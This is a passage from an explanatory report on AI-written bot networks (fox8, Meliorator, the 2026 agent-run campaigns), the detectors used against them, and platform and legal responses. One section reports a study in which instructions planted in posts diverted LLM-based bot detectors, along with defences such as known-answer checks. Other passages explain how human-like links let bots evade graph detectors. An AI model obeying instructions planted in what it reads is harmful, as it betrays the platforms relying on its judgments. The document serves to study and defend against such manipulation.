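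Current evidence is stronger that biographies influence people than that they influence follow recommenders. In the Brazilian experiment described earlier, users were more than twice as likely to follow back an account that showed their own political side as one that showed the other. Each follow adds a link to the graph, which a recommender can use even if it doesn't process the biography.

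## The fox8 botnet and detectors that read text and links

In early 2023, more than a thousand Twitter accounts were posting text that ChatGPT had apparently written. They had biographies, selfies and followers, and they replied to each other's tweets. Yang and Menczer (2023) named this network fox8 in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Its operator combined written profiles with links, and the bot detectors of the time missed nearly all of the accounts.

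### The slips that exposed fox8

ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock reply that identified it as an AI language model. A program that posts whatever the model returns will sometimes post these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for tweets posted between October 2022 and April 2023 that contained "as an AI language model" and found 12,226 from 9,112 accounts.

The researchers checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, and one was called fox8. The researchers found 1,140 accounts that had linked to at least one of them.

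Most of the 1,140 accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator may have bought or taken over many of them. On average, they had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted 150 times. Their biographies often mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, and their selfies came from other people's pages on Instagram and elsewhere.

Each account followed about 13 others in the botnet and had about as many followers there. These numbers varied little between accounts. Most real users have few followers and a few have a great many, so this uniformity suggests that a program assigned the links. The accounts also replied to each other about twelve times as often as the other accounts in the search results did.

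But fox8 was connected to the rest of Twitter. About 60 of the average account's 74 followers were outside the botnet's 1,140 known accounts, although some of those followers may have been unidentified bots. This matters for defences like SybilRank, which look for groups of fake accounts with few links to real people.

The botnet mainly promoted cryptocurrency. About 3% of its tweets linked to the three websites, which were registered within two days of each other in February 2023. The sites copied articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

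### Only careless operators leave slips

The 1,140 accounts in fox8 and the 7,972 others that the researchers used for comparison add up to the 9,112 that the search found, so every account in the sample had posted a telltale phrase. The sample leaves out any account in the botnet that never posted one, so the real network may have been larger.

The same problem makes it hard to generalise from fox8 to other botnets. An operator could have removed the refusals with a simple keyword filter, or used a model that seldom refuses. Yang and Menczer think fox8 was probably a small part of a larger problem. That is plausible, but a search that finds only careless operators can't show how many careful ones there are, or whether their accounts behave similarly.

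The tweets that revealed a language model give a distorted picture of what fox8 posted. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81% were refusals to write something harmful. Harmless requests rarely produce refusals, so this doesn't mean that most of the botnet's posts were harmful. Another 12% came from requests that the model couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet to reply to it, which suggests that the operator also used ChatGPT to hold conversations.

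### How the detectors of 2023 performed

Botometer was a widely used detector that combined more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and network. It learned to weigh these features from accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, and gave each account a score from 0 to 5. With a cutoff of 2.5, it caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT's release, on bots that behaved differently. Yang and Menczer write that even human experts couldn't easily identify the fox8 accounts one at a time.

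Detectors of AI-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave scores near zero to everything the botnet posted, including the refusals. OpenAI's own classifier usually identified the refusals as AI-written, but its scores for the other tweets were spread across the whole range.

Averaging OpenAI's scores over all of an account's tweets looked more promising. The average was 57.7 for fox8 accounts and 48.6 for human ones. With the best cutoff, this method reached an F1 of 0.84. (F1 combines precision and recall, and it is 1 only when both are perfect.)

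The researchers then tried the method on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Half the accounts in the first test had been bots, but bots that used language models were probably rare on Twitter, so most of the accounts it flagged belonged to people. Very short tweets made this worse, as "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60.

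Yang and Menczer argue that the accounts' shared links, hashtags and replies could have exposed them as a group. They don't report testing a detector of that kind, and they warn that signals from fox8 might not work on other botnets.

### From account features to links

*TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes how detectors and bots changed in response to each other. Early detectors relied mostly on account features, such as follower counts and the length of a username, and bot operators learned to adjust these. Later detectors used language models to turn biographies and posts into embeddings. Some bots then hid their spam among ordinary tweets copied from real people.

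Newer detectors add a graph neural network (GNN), because a bot can look normal by itself and still have unusual connections to other accounts. Botometer also used network data, but people had to choose its features in advance, whereas a GNN learns features from labelled examples.

### BotRGCN, step by step

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, present a typical GNN detector. It starts with four kinds of data about each account:

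- A language model called RoBERTa turns the biography into an embedding.
- The same model turns each post into an embedding, and BotRGCN averages them.
- Six numbers describe the account, including its followers, likes and days of activity. BotRGCN rescales each to show how far it is from the average.
- Eleven facts describe the account's settings, such as whether it is verified and whether it still has the default picture.

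BotRGCN shortens each of these and joins them into one list of numbers, x(i), for account *i*. It then passes messages over two kinds of link, because following someone and having them follow you mean different things. One round is

x′(i) = W₀ x(i) + W₁ · MEAN{ x(j) : *i* follows *j* } + W₂ · MEAN{ x(j) : *j* follows *i* }

W₀, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the model learns during training. After two rounds, a small neural network turns the result into a probability that the account is a bot.

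Suppose each list holds just one number, which is positive for accounts that look like bots and negative for those that look human. Finn, a fake account with a convincing biography, scores −0.2. Finn follows Ana (−1), Ben (−0.6) and Gina (0.4), whose average is −0.4. Only two fakes, Gina (0.4) and Hugo (0.8), follow Finn, and their average is 0.6. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, Finn's new number is

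1 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.6 = 0.8

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), converts these numbers to probabilities. Finn's own data gave a 45% chance that Finn is a bot, and one round of messages raised it to 69%.

If Ana and Ben had followed Finn back, the average for Finn's followers would be −0.1 instead of 0.6. Finn's number would fall to −0.6 and the probability to 35%. A fake account that persuades real people to follow it therefore gains both an audience and some protection from this kind of detector.

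### How much the links add

Researchers usually test such detectors on two collections of Twitter accounts. TwiBot-20 has about 230,000 accounts, with 5,237 labelled "human" and 6,589 labelled "bot". *TwiBot-20* (Feng, 2021) found that existing detectors did worse on this collection than their developers had reported on other data. TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, 14% of them labelled as bots.

In its original study, BotRGCN correctly classified 84.6% of TwiBot-20's test accounts, compared with 55.8% for Botometer. Botometer was about as accurate as labeling every account a bot, which would be right about 56% of the time.

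For TwiBot-22, Feng and colleagues reran 35 detectors on both collections and seven others. They also ran six detectors without the links to measure how much the links contributed. The table shows the results for BotRGCN and RGT, a related GNN.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-22 accuracy | TwiBot-22 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 85.7% | 79.7% | 0.575 |
| BotRGCN without links | 82.6% | 75.4% | 0.412 |
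| RGT | 86.6% | 76.5% | 0.429 |
| RGT without links | 82.6% | 75.4% | 0.412 |

The links raised BotRGCN's accuracy by three or four percentage points. Accuracy is a poor measure on TwiBot-22, though, because labeling every account human would be correct for 86% of the whole collection. BotRGCN's F1 rose much more, from 0.412 to 0.575. Without links, RGT did exactly as well as BotRGCN, but adding them barely helped it on TwiBot-22, so the benefit of links depends a lot on how a detector uses them.

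Without links, the other four detectors all had a lower F1, but often by less than 0.01. The accuracy of one rose by 1.9 points on TwiBot-20.

Detectors that use links still performed better overall. They took the top five places on TwiBot-20. On TwiBot-22, the best detector that didn't use links relied only on account features and was 3.2 points less accurate than BotRGCN.

### Labels that came partly from detectors

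Nobody knows for certain which accounts on Twitter are bots, so these scores measure agreement with labels that may be wrong. Crowd workers labelled TwiBot-20. For TwiBot-22, five experts examined each of 1,000 accounts, and the researchers used the experts' judgments to train several programs. These programs and some simple rules then labelled the other 999,000 accounts. The final labels matched the experts' labels on 90.5% of the accounts the researchers had set aside as a check.

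If about a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score only about 90%. One detector may also score slightly higher than another because it reproduces more of the labeling errors.

This is a particular concern for TwiBot-22 because the programs that produced its labels included GCN, GAT and the kind of GNN that BotRGCN uses. BotRGCN, GAT and GCN were also the three most accurate detectors on TwiBot-22, and they may have an advantage because similar programs helped produce the labels. The results on TwiBot-20 are better evidence for the value of links, since people labeled its accounts.

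### Detectors on unfamiliar accounts

A detector that does well on one collection can do much worse on another. SGBot, which uses account features, correctly classified 99.2% of accounts in a collection from the 2018 US midterm elections, but only 75.1% in TwiBot-22. It was trained on data from each collection before being tested, so the drop mainly shows that some test sets are much easier than others.

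To test detectors on unfamiliar accounts, Feng and colleagues divided part of TwiBot-22 into ten communities, then trained each detector on one community and tested it on the others. BotRGCN had the best average score, by 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that patterns in links carry over to new communities better than some other signals. However, GAT, which also uses links, scored 2.6 points lower on unfamiliar communities than LOBO, which doesn't use them, even though GAT had beaten LOBO in the ordinary tests on both collections.

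All ten communities came from one platform and one period. A bot run by a language model in 2026 may differ from TwiBot-22's bots much more than those communities differ from each other.

### Detectors trained on language-model bots

Because fox8 is one of very few public examples of language-model bots from a real platform, researchers have created simulated ones. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated social network in which such bots post and comment. Detectors that worked on older collections did worse on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24.

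*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a detector designed for these bots. The detector uses GPT-2, an older language model, to process an account's profile text. It also writes the account's history as a string of letters that stand for posts, retweets and replies, then measures how much a standard program can compress the string. Repetitive histories compress more. Finally, it uses scores from two detectors of AI-written text.

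TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of fox8 and its human comparison accounts, and 97.5% of the accounts in BotSim-24. A version that used only profile data did just as well on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, at 99.0%. Without the profile data, accuracy fell to 92.8% on fox8 and 78.3% on BotSim-24. Once the detector had the profiles, analysing behaviour and AI-written text did not improve its accuracy on these datasets.

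TRACE-Bot could have scored 98.5% on fox8 by recognising one operator's style, or the differences between data collections, without learning much about language models. The bots in the training and test data came from the same botnet, and many had biographies about cryptocurrency. The human accounts came from collections made years before ChatGPT. In an example that Wang and colleagues discuss, the bot's display name mentioned Bitcoin and its biography was full of crypto hashtags. They didn't train TRACE-Bot on one botnet and test it on another, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new operator.

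### GraphMind and human-like links

In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real accounts from TwiBot-20 and 1,000 bots from GraphMind, a simulated botnet whose links resemble those of a human network. They had trained the detectors on TwiBot-22, so the training data included none of these bots. The table compares the detectors' accuracy on GraphMind and BotSim-24.

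| Detector | Main data | BotSim-24 | GraphMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Account features | 75.7% | 69.3% |
| Text-based detector | Posts | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| GCN | Account data and links | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| GAT | Account data and links | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| BotRGCN | Account data and several kinds of link | 89.9% | 72.4% |

The text-based detector did no better than chance on GraphMind, but it had done equally badly on BotSim-24, so human-like links can't explain its failure. Those links do seem to explain much of BotRGCN's decline, since its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 87.5% when Bu and colleagues removed the human-like patterns of following and interaction from their botnet.

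The individual percentages are less reliable than that comparison. Bu and colleagues report 89.9% for BotRGCN on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues report between 57% and 69%, depending on the version, even though they trained it on BotSim-24 itself, which should have made the task easier. The two studies must have set up the detector or the data quite differently.

In *ROBCTRL*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also report that simulated bots can make GNN detectors less accurate, even when the attacker can't see how the detectors work.

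### Whether simulated botnets resemble real ones

GraphMind's bots may have faced easier conditions than real ones, because they never had to persuade a suspicious person to follow them and no platform could suspend them. A company like Meta can also compare the devices and internet addresses behind accounts, as Facebook's DEC system does, while these detectors use only public data.

The bots could also link to each other freely, which is the easy part of building a fake network. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that such a botnet often stays isolated from the wider network, and suggest using this to detect it. BotRGCN may miss that isolation because its two rounds of messages only reach accounts up to two links away. A method like SybilRank, which follows links across the whole network, might still find the botnet.

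Simulations can also make bots look easier to catch than they are. In BotSim-24 and two other simulated botnets, most accounts had no useful links, and fewer than 2% of pairs could reach each other by following links. The fox8 accounts each followed about 13 others in the botnet and had followers outside it. Detectors that did well on these simulations may have relied on the bots' poor connections, a weakness that a real botnet had already largely avoided in 2023.

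The fox8 botnet's links fall somewhere between those in the simulations. Its accounts were far better connected than BotSim's, but their links were too uniform to look human. GraphMind is therefore good evidence that today's GNN detectors depend on bots having crude links, but weak evidence about how many bots would escape detection on a live platform, where getting human-like links takes time and other people's cooperation.

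### Defending detectors that use language models

A platform can also give an account's data to a large language model and ask whether the account is a bot. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested this on 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20. Each model received an account's profile data and all its tweets, but not its links. Two small open models, Llama and Gemma, were right about 90% of the time. A third, Mistral, labeled nearly every account human, so it was right only about half the time.

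Such a detector can be manipulated in a new way because the text it classifies can also influence the classification. In Orenstein and Birman's tests, rewritten posts lowered the average accuracy of Llama and Gemma from 90.0% to 72.5%, and posts containing instructions to the model lowered it to about 48%.

They tried several defences, but none worked against every attack. In some, they warned the model that the posts might have been altered, or told it to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and sudden changes of topic. In another, the "known-answer" check, they gave the model an extra task whose answer they already knew. If the model didn't return that answer, something in the account's posts had probably diverted it from its instructions.

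How well these defences worked also depended on the model. Warnings with examples helped Llama with rewritten posts but made Gemma less accurate. The known-answer check raised Llama's average accuracy against planted instructions from 49% to 86%, but Gemma's only from 47% to 50%.

Orenstein and Birman therefore combined the more successful defences in a system called LSABRE, which works in three steps:

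1. Several pairings of a model and a check examine the account's data and vote on whether someone has manipulated it.
2. If the vote finds manipulation, LSABRE adds protective instructions to the question it will put to the bot detector. Otherwise it leaves the question unchanged.
3. The detector decides whether the account is a bot. LSABRE also reports how confident it is that the data were manipulated.

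The platform doesn't need to retrain the detector or know how it works, so it can add LSABRE to a commercial model.

| Test | Accuracy | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| Rewritten posts, no defence | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| Under attack, with LSABRE | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

LSABRE recovered most of the lost accuracy by catching more bots, but it also flagged slightly more humans than the undefended detector did. If 14% of accounts were bots, as in TwiBot-22, about half of the accounts it flagged would be human, so a platform would need further checks before suspending anyone.

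LSABRE may also be somewhat less effective than this result suggests, because Orenstein and Birman chose parts that had already done well against these same attacks. An attacker who knew about LSABRE could look for posts that pass its first vote, and LSABRE would then never use the protective instructions.

The underlying detectors weren't very stable either. When the researchers repeated their first test about six months later, with no manipulation, Llama's accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 84.9% and Gemma's from 89.3% to 79.5%. They suspect that model updates caused the drop. A platform that relied on such a detector would have to keep testing it on accounts whose status it already knew.

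Orenstein and Birman left out links because they wanted to study the data that attackers can change most easily. They note that network connections are hard to establish, which is a good reason for a platform to use links alongside a language model. Rewriting a bot's posts doesn't change who follows it, and GraphMind's human-like links would be harder to build among real people than in a simulation.

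## From Meliorator to the agent-run accounts of 2026

In July 2024 the United States and its allies exposed a Russian bot farm whose software gave fake accounts a political identity and had them follow genuine accounts that matched it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024), in *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, announced a search of 968 accounts on X and the seizure of two domains. X suspended the remaining accounts.

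According to the department, the state news network RT developed the bot farm and Russia's security service, the FSB, operated it. This attribution rests on investigators' sworn statements, not a court verdict. But the investigators had also analysed the bot farm's software, Meliorator, so they didn't have to guess how it worked from the posts alone.

### Meliorator's personas

Much of what is known about Meliorator comes from the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory it wrote with American, Canadian and Dutch partners. RT had access to the software as early as 2022. To create a fake identity, an operator picked a general type of person, and the program filled in whatever the operator left blank, including a location, an ideology and biographical details. These identities were called "souls", and the actions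 they could perform, such as liking, reposting and commenting, were called "thoughts".

The busiest personas spread most of the messages and had complete profiles, with a name, a location, an AI-generated photograph and a short biography that indicated their politics. Other personas had little more than a username and mainly liked what somebody else had shared. They could do without a biography, presumably because few people check who liked a post.

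Meliorator built a third set of personas without AI, using data from a web crawler or other sources. These accounts were very active, gained followers, and repeated disinformation from bots and real people. The agencies thought these accounts looked the most legitimate.

The personas followed genuine accounts that matched the politics and interests in their biographies. Most of the accounts they followed had more than 100,000 followers. The personas also followed other bots and well-known politicians whom anyone interested in American politics might follow.

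### Biographies and links that agree

A person who gets a reply from a stranger may look at the stranger's profile. If the biography mentions conservative politics and the account follows conservative politicians, the two seem to confirm each other, although the same operator chose both. In the Brazilian experiment described earlier, people were more likely to follow back an account that showed their own politics.

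Ranking systems can make a similar mistake because they are built on the assumption that people link to others like themselves. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for politics and one for gardening, and Finn's biography scores (0.9, 0.1). The cosine similarity between his biography and the average of the accounts he follows is 0.99 if that average is (0.8, 0.2), but only 0.35 if it is (0.2, 0.8). A defence that looks for odd pairs of neighbours would not flag Finn in the first case.

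Well-chosen follows are of limited help against a detector like BotRGCN, which also looks at who follows an account. In the earlier example, BotRGCN gave a 69% chance that Finn was a bot. If Finn stopped following Gina, another fake, the average for the accounts Finn follows would fall from −0.4 to −0.8, and Finn's number would be

1 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.8) + 2 × 0.6 = 0.6

which is a 65% chance. When Ana and Ben followed Finn back, the chance fell to 35%. The weights are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of link is real. An operator can choose a persona's biography and whom it follows, but other people decide whether to follow it.

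Following famous accounts also does little to bring a persona closer to any particular user. If a recommender divides the value of a shared contact by that contact's number of followers, sharing a neighbour with 50 followers counts 2,000 times as much as sharing a politician with 100,000.

The FBI and its partners show that Meliorator's operators tried to make text and links agree, but there is no measurement of how much this helped. They give no figures for how many people followed the personas or reacted to their posts.

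### Two campaigns about American technology

By 2026 operators could also have a language model write the posts. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT users, probably working from China, whom the company had banned.

The first group wrote comments and made comic strips for X about data centres raising household electricity bills. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and linked to genuine news stories. They also posed as Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a YouTuber who criticised the United States. In a work report about Facebook, they recommended creating trustworthy personas with a daily life and having the accounts interact with each other. Meliorator combined profiles and links in much the same way.

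OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. It based this on their prompts, written in Simplified Chinese, and on work reports they had uploaded or asked ChatGPT to edit.

The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its members used terms typical of China's public security system, and one called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI couldn't establish whom the members worked for, but it linked them to other X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Accounts from the two sets had reposted one another and quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other.

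OpenAI doesn't give total account or follower numbers for either campaign, but it found that most posts got little or no visible engagement. It put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

OpenAI has a stake here because it builds data centres and was itself a target, so its interpretation of the operators' motives calls for some caution. Its finding of low engagement is more convincing, because a company that wanted to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to report that almost nobody responded. OpenAI also has evidence that social networks lack, because it can read the instructions behind the posts.

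X made a related announcement in August. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026), the company had identified about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 posted about data centres and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. That is one account in a thousand, too few to describe the whole bot farm as a campaign against data centres. X called the accounts "suspected Chinese" but gave no evidence of a link to China, no follower or engagement figures, and no description of what the other accounts were doing. Its announcement is therefore much weaker evidence than OpenAI's report.

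### Accounts run by agents

Meliorator carried out actions from prepared scenarios, whereas an AI agent can choose its own steps. It can decide which post to answer, write the reply and then respond to whoever answers. Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times on September 18, 2026 (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*) that hundreds of such agents had opened and run networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents used Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify.

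The claims came from security researchers and unnamed US officials. They attributed one campaign to the Chinese state, one to the Iranian state and two to private companies in Israel, and called the campaigns crude. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the Times report, notes that there were fewer details about the Chinese campaign, whose size and audience remain unknown.

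The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, shared memes critical of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. They had nearly 80,000 followers, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Three weeks earlier, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same network. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers in total. The personas included activists, students and graphic designers, supposedly from cities such as San Diego and Atlanta.

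A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the Iran-linked network had produced "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The operators had also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate on content, without success.

Meta says that AI generated some of this network's content, but doesn't describe the accounts as agent-run. It also says it has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand, so the number of accounts isn't evidence of automation. The officials may have had evidence that Meta lacked or didn't publish, but the claim that agents ran this network at every stage depends on sources who haven't shown their evidence.

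There is better evidence that agents ran the accounts of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, because the company admits it. A US official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports a different version from the firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, who said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. He said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement and had little success.

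Sellek called the work defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posting on both sides would be consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the firm. As in the earlier bot experiments, the people who read the comments hadn't agreed to take part.

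### More accounts, not always more followers

Every influence network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some way, and Meta says this was far less common a year earlier. The networks' audiences varied widely.

| Origin and main audience | Removed by Meta | Instagram followers | Page followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, to the United States | 35 accounts | 79,400 | none reported |
| Israel, to several countries | 1,259 accounts, 4 Pages | 248,000 | 32,500 |
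| Iran, to Azerbaijan | 111 accounts, 7 Pages | 77,200 | 23,600 |
| France and Spain, to France and Africa | 14 accounts, 24 Pages | 5,400 | 184,200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, to Europe and the United States | 88 accounts | 500 | none reported |
| Russia, to France and other Western countries | 15 accounts, 9 Pages | 200 | 200 |

The network from France and Spain had only 38 accounts and Pages but spent about $21,400 on advertising, which may explain much of its following. Meta linked it to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. The Israeli network, which Meta considers a business with several clients, used many of its accounts to post AI-generated comments on its main accounts' posts, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". The commenting accounts were meant to make the main ones look popular, so followers per account would be a misleading measure of the network's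 success. Meta also doesn't say how many of any network's followers were real people.

The Russian network in the last row had some of the most elaborate profiles. It used fake analysts and journalists to promote an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute. AI generated their photographs, biographies and videos of them speaking to the camera. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) adds that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work.

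About 200 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas, while the Iranian meme accounts had nearly 400 times as many followers. The comparison shows that a detailed, consistent identity isn't enough to attract an audience, but the operations differed in too many ways for it to show that memes work better than biographies. The Russian operators did better on Telegram, where OpenAI found that their channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

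*More sophistication, less slop*, by the US national-security contractor Two Six Technologies, reports that Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The company thinks the operators probably used AI to improve their content rather than to post more. It counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts on X for each country in all three years, and found that operators weren't widely using agents to create accounts.

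Those counts are hard to compare with the bot farm of 200,000 accounts on X. Many of those accounts may have been dormant or unrelated to politics. The contractor, Two Six Technologies, can only count the fakes it recognises, so if operators became better at hiding, it would see fewer posts even if the true number had risen. Its findings are still a useful check on the assumption that making text easier to produce must lead to much more of it.

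### The warning about AI swarms

In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues published *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* in *Science*. Filippo Menczer, who helped expose fox8, is a co-author. The paper describes a swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that work towards a shared goal and adjust to how people respond.

Older botnets often repeated the same messages, which made them easier to find. Agents can reword a message, map a network to find communities worth joining, and test which messages get a response. The researchers fear that this could produce a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to have reached it independently, and one party could use a swarm of agents to fake that independence.

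The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June don't show this happening. People prompted ChatGPT for comments and images, and hardly anyone responded to the campaigns. IntelEye's test came closer to a swarm because agents controlled the accounts, but it also seems to have had little effect.

This is a good reason to doubt that automation alone brings influence. Agents make it cheaper to write posts and run accounts, but if the main difficulty is getting real people's attention, ten times as many accounts may achieve very little.

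Low engagement in 2026 doesn't refute the warning, which concerns what agents could soon do. The Times's sources called the current campaigns crude, and investigators are more likely to find careless operators, as they did with fox8. Likes and replies may also be the wrong measure of a false consensus, since someone who reads twenty comments that all agree might draw a conclusion from them without clicking on anything. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) asks whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all, which can't be settled with follower counts.

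The 2026 cases therefore support the researchers' claim that operators can automate more of a campaign, but not yet the stronger claim that swarms can create a convincing consensus among real people.

### What takedowns achieve

Removing accounts is the usual response, and it can end a particular network. Meta says it found this year's operations through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, signals that AI-written text doesn't hide. But Meta concludes that removals usually displace operators instead of stopping them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has followed since 2022, disappeared from the company's platforms in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election.

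Replacement accounts are easy to find. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell later, when their age would make them look more genuine. Meta reported them under fraud, but an influence operation could also buy such accounts, as IntelEye did.

AI companies can also cut off operators, but only those who use a model the company hosts. OpenAI banned the groups it found, and its information about the Burke Institute led Meta to that network. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that nobody can shut down a model that runs on an operator's own hardware. The operators in the September report had mostly turned off their models' safeguards, so the social networks had to stop them.

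Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for coordination that is very unlikely to arise by chance and having outsiders audit the results. This method doesn't require users to give their names, but it could flag activists who coordinate openly. The researchers also suggest testing platforms against simulated swarms, though these may differ from real ones, just as the simulated botnets described earlier differed from fox8.

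Two of their other proposals fit this year's cases well. The first is an observatory where platforms and researchers would share evidence. OpenAI's tip to Meta shows how useful sharing can be, while X's announcement gave outsiders almost nothing to check. The second is to stop people from earning money from fake engagement. This would make fake accounts less attractive to businesses, but it would have less effect on a state that pays for influence without expecting a profit.

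### Checking that a person runs the account

After analysing Meliorator, the FBI and its partners advised platforms to consider checking that a human creates and operates each account. They compared this to the "Know Your Customer" rules under which banks verify their clients' identities.

Such a check would make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but it wouldn't necessarily show who controls them later. A real person can pass it and then sell the account or let an agent use it. A check at sign-up would also miss accounts that already exist, such as the old ones in fox8. Repeated checks would catch more of these handovers, but they would also bother honest users more often. Platforms would also need an exception for useful bots that are openly labeled as bots.

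The greater harm is to people who have good reasons to hide their names. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report also tried to harass dissidents abroad, and a platform's record of verified names would help anyone who wanted to do the same. In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before they could post. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's websites in 2011, and the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year.

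Schroeder and colleagues favour optional checks that protect privacy. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe one version in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted organisation, such as a government office, confirms once that someone is a real person without a credential, then issues one. The person's device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing a name. The device gives each website a different pseudonym, so two websites can't use the pseudonyms to match their records, but one website can tell if the same person tries to register twice.

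With a limit of one account per credential, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of 10,000 people. The limit would make a large botnet much more expensive, but it would do less against an operation like the Iranian one, which needed only 35 accounts. An organisation would also have to decide who counts as a distinct person, and anyone it wrongly turned away could lose access to much of the internet. Douceur's result implies that Sybils are hard to prevent without such an organisation.

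### Legal duties in 2026

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks every year, including manipulation through fake accounts, and take reasonable steps against them. The act doesn't require platforms to identify their users. These large platforms must also publish transparency reports twice a year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company moved its reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 partly to match this requirement.

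A platform that claims to verify people must do so. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for a blue "verified" mark without a meaningful identity check. The mark could make a fake account look more trustworthy than one without it.

The EU's AI Act also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Honest companies can easily comply, but an operator who secretly uses a modified model is unlikely to. California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive Californians in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but it doesn't require platforms to search for such bots.

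Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal foreign interference. It also provides for the largest services to offer adults ways to verify their identity and filter out unverified accounts. Verification is optional, which protects anonymity but means fake accounts can still reach anyone who doesn't use the filter.

The United States has no general federal law that bans fake accounts or requires platforms to check that their users are human. In the Meliorator case, the Justice Department used sanctions and money-laundering laws to seize the two domains, because the FSB had used and paid for American internet services. Those laws would be of little use against an American company that ran the same software for an American client.

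## Finding coordinated accounts in the 2024 US election

Many fake accounts, like those in fox8, look ordinary when examined individually, and bot detectors can't find automation in an account that a person runs by hand. Investigators have therefore begun to look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. An operator who wants a website or slogan to seem popular needs many accounts to promote it, so even convincing accounts can be linked by what they promote.

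Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and used it to find coordinated Twitter accounts in settings ranging from US elections to the Syrian civil war. The method needs no labelled examples of bots, and it works whether people or programs run the accounts.

In *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024) used a version of this method to search X for coordinated accounts before the 2024 US presidential election. They collected 17.8 million posts about the election, written by 2.7 million accounts between May and July 2024. They then followed the suspicious accounts' links to YouTube and the wider web.

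### From shared links to a network

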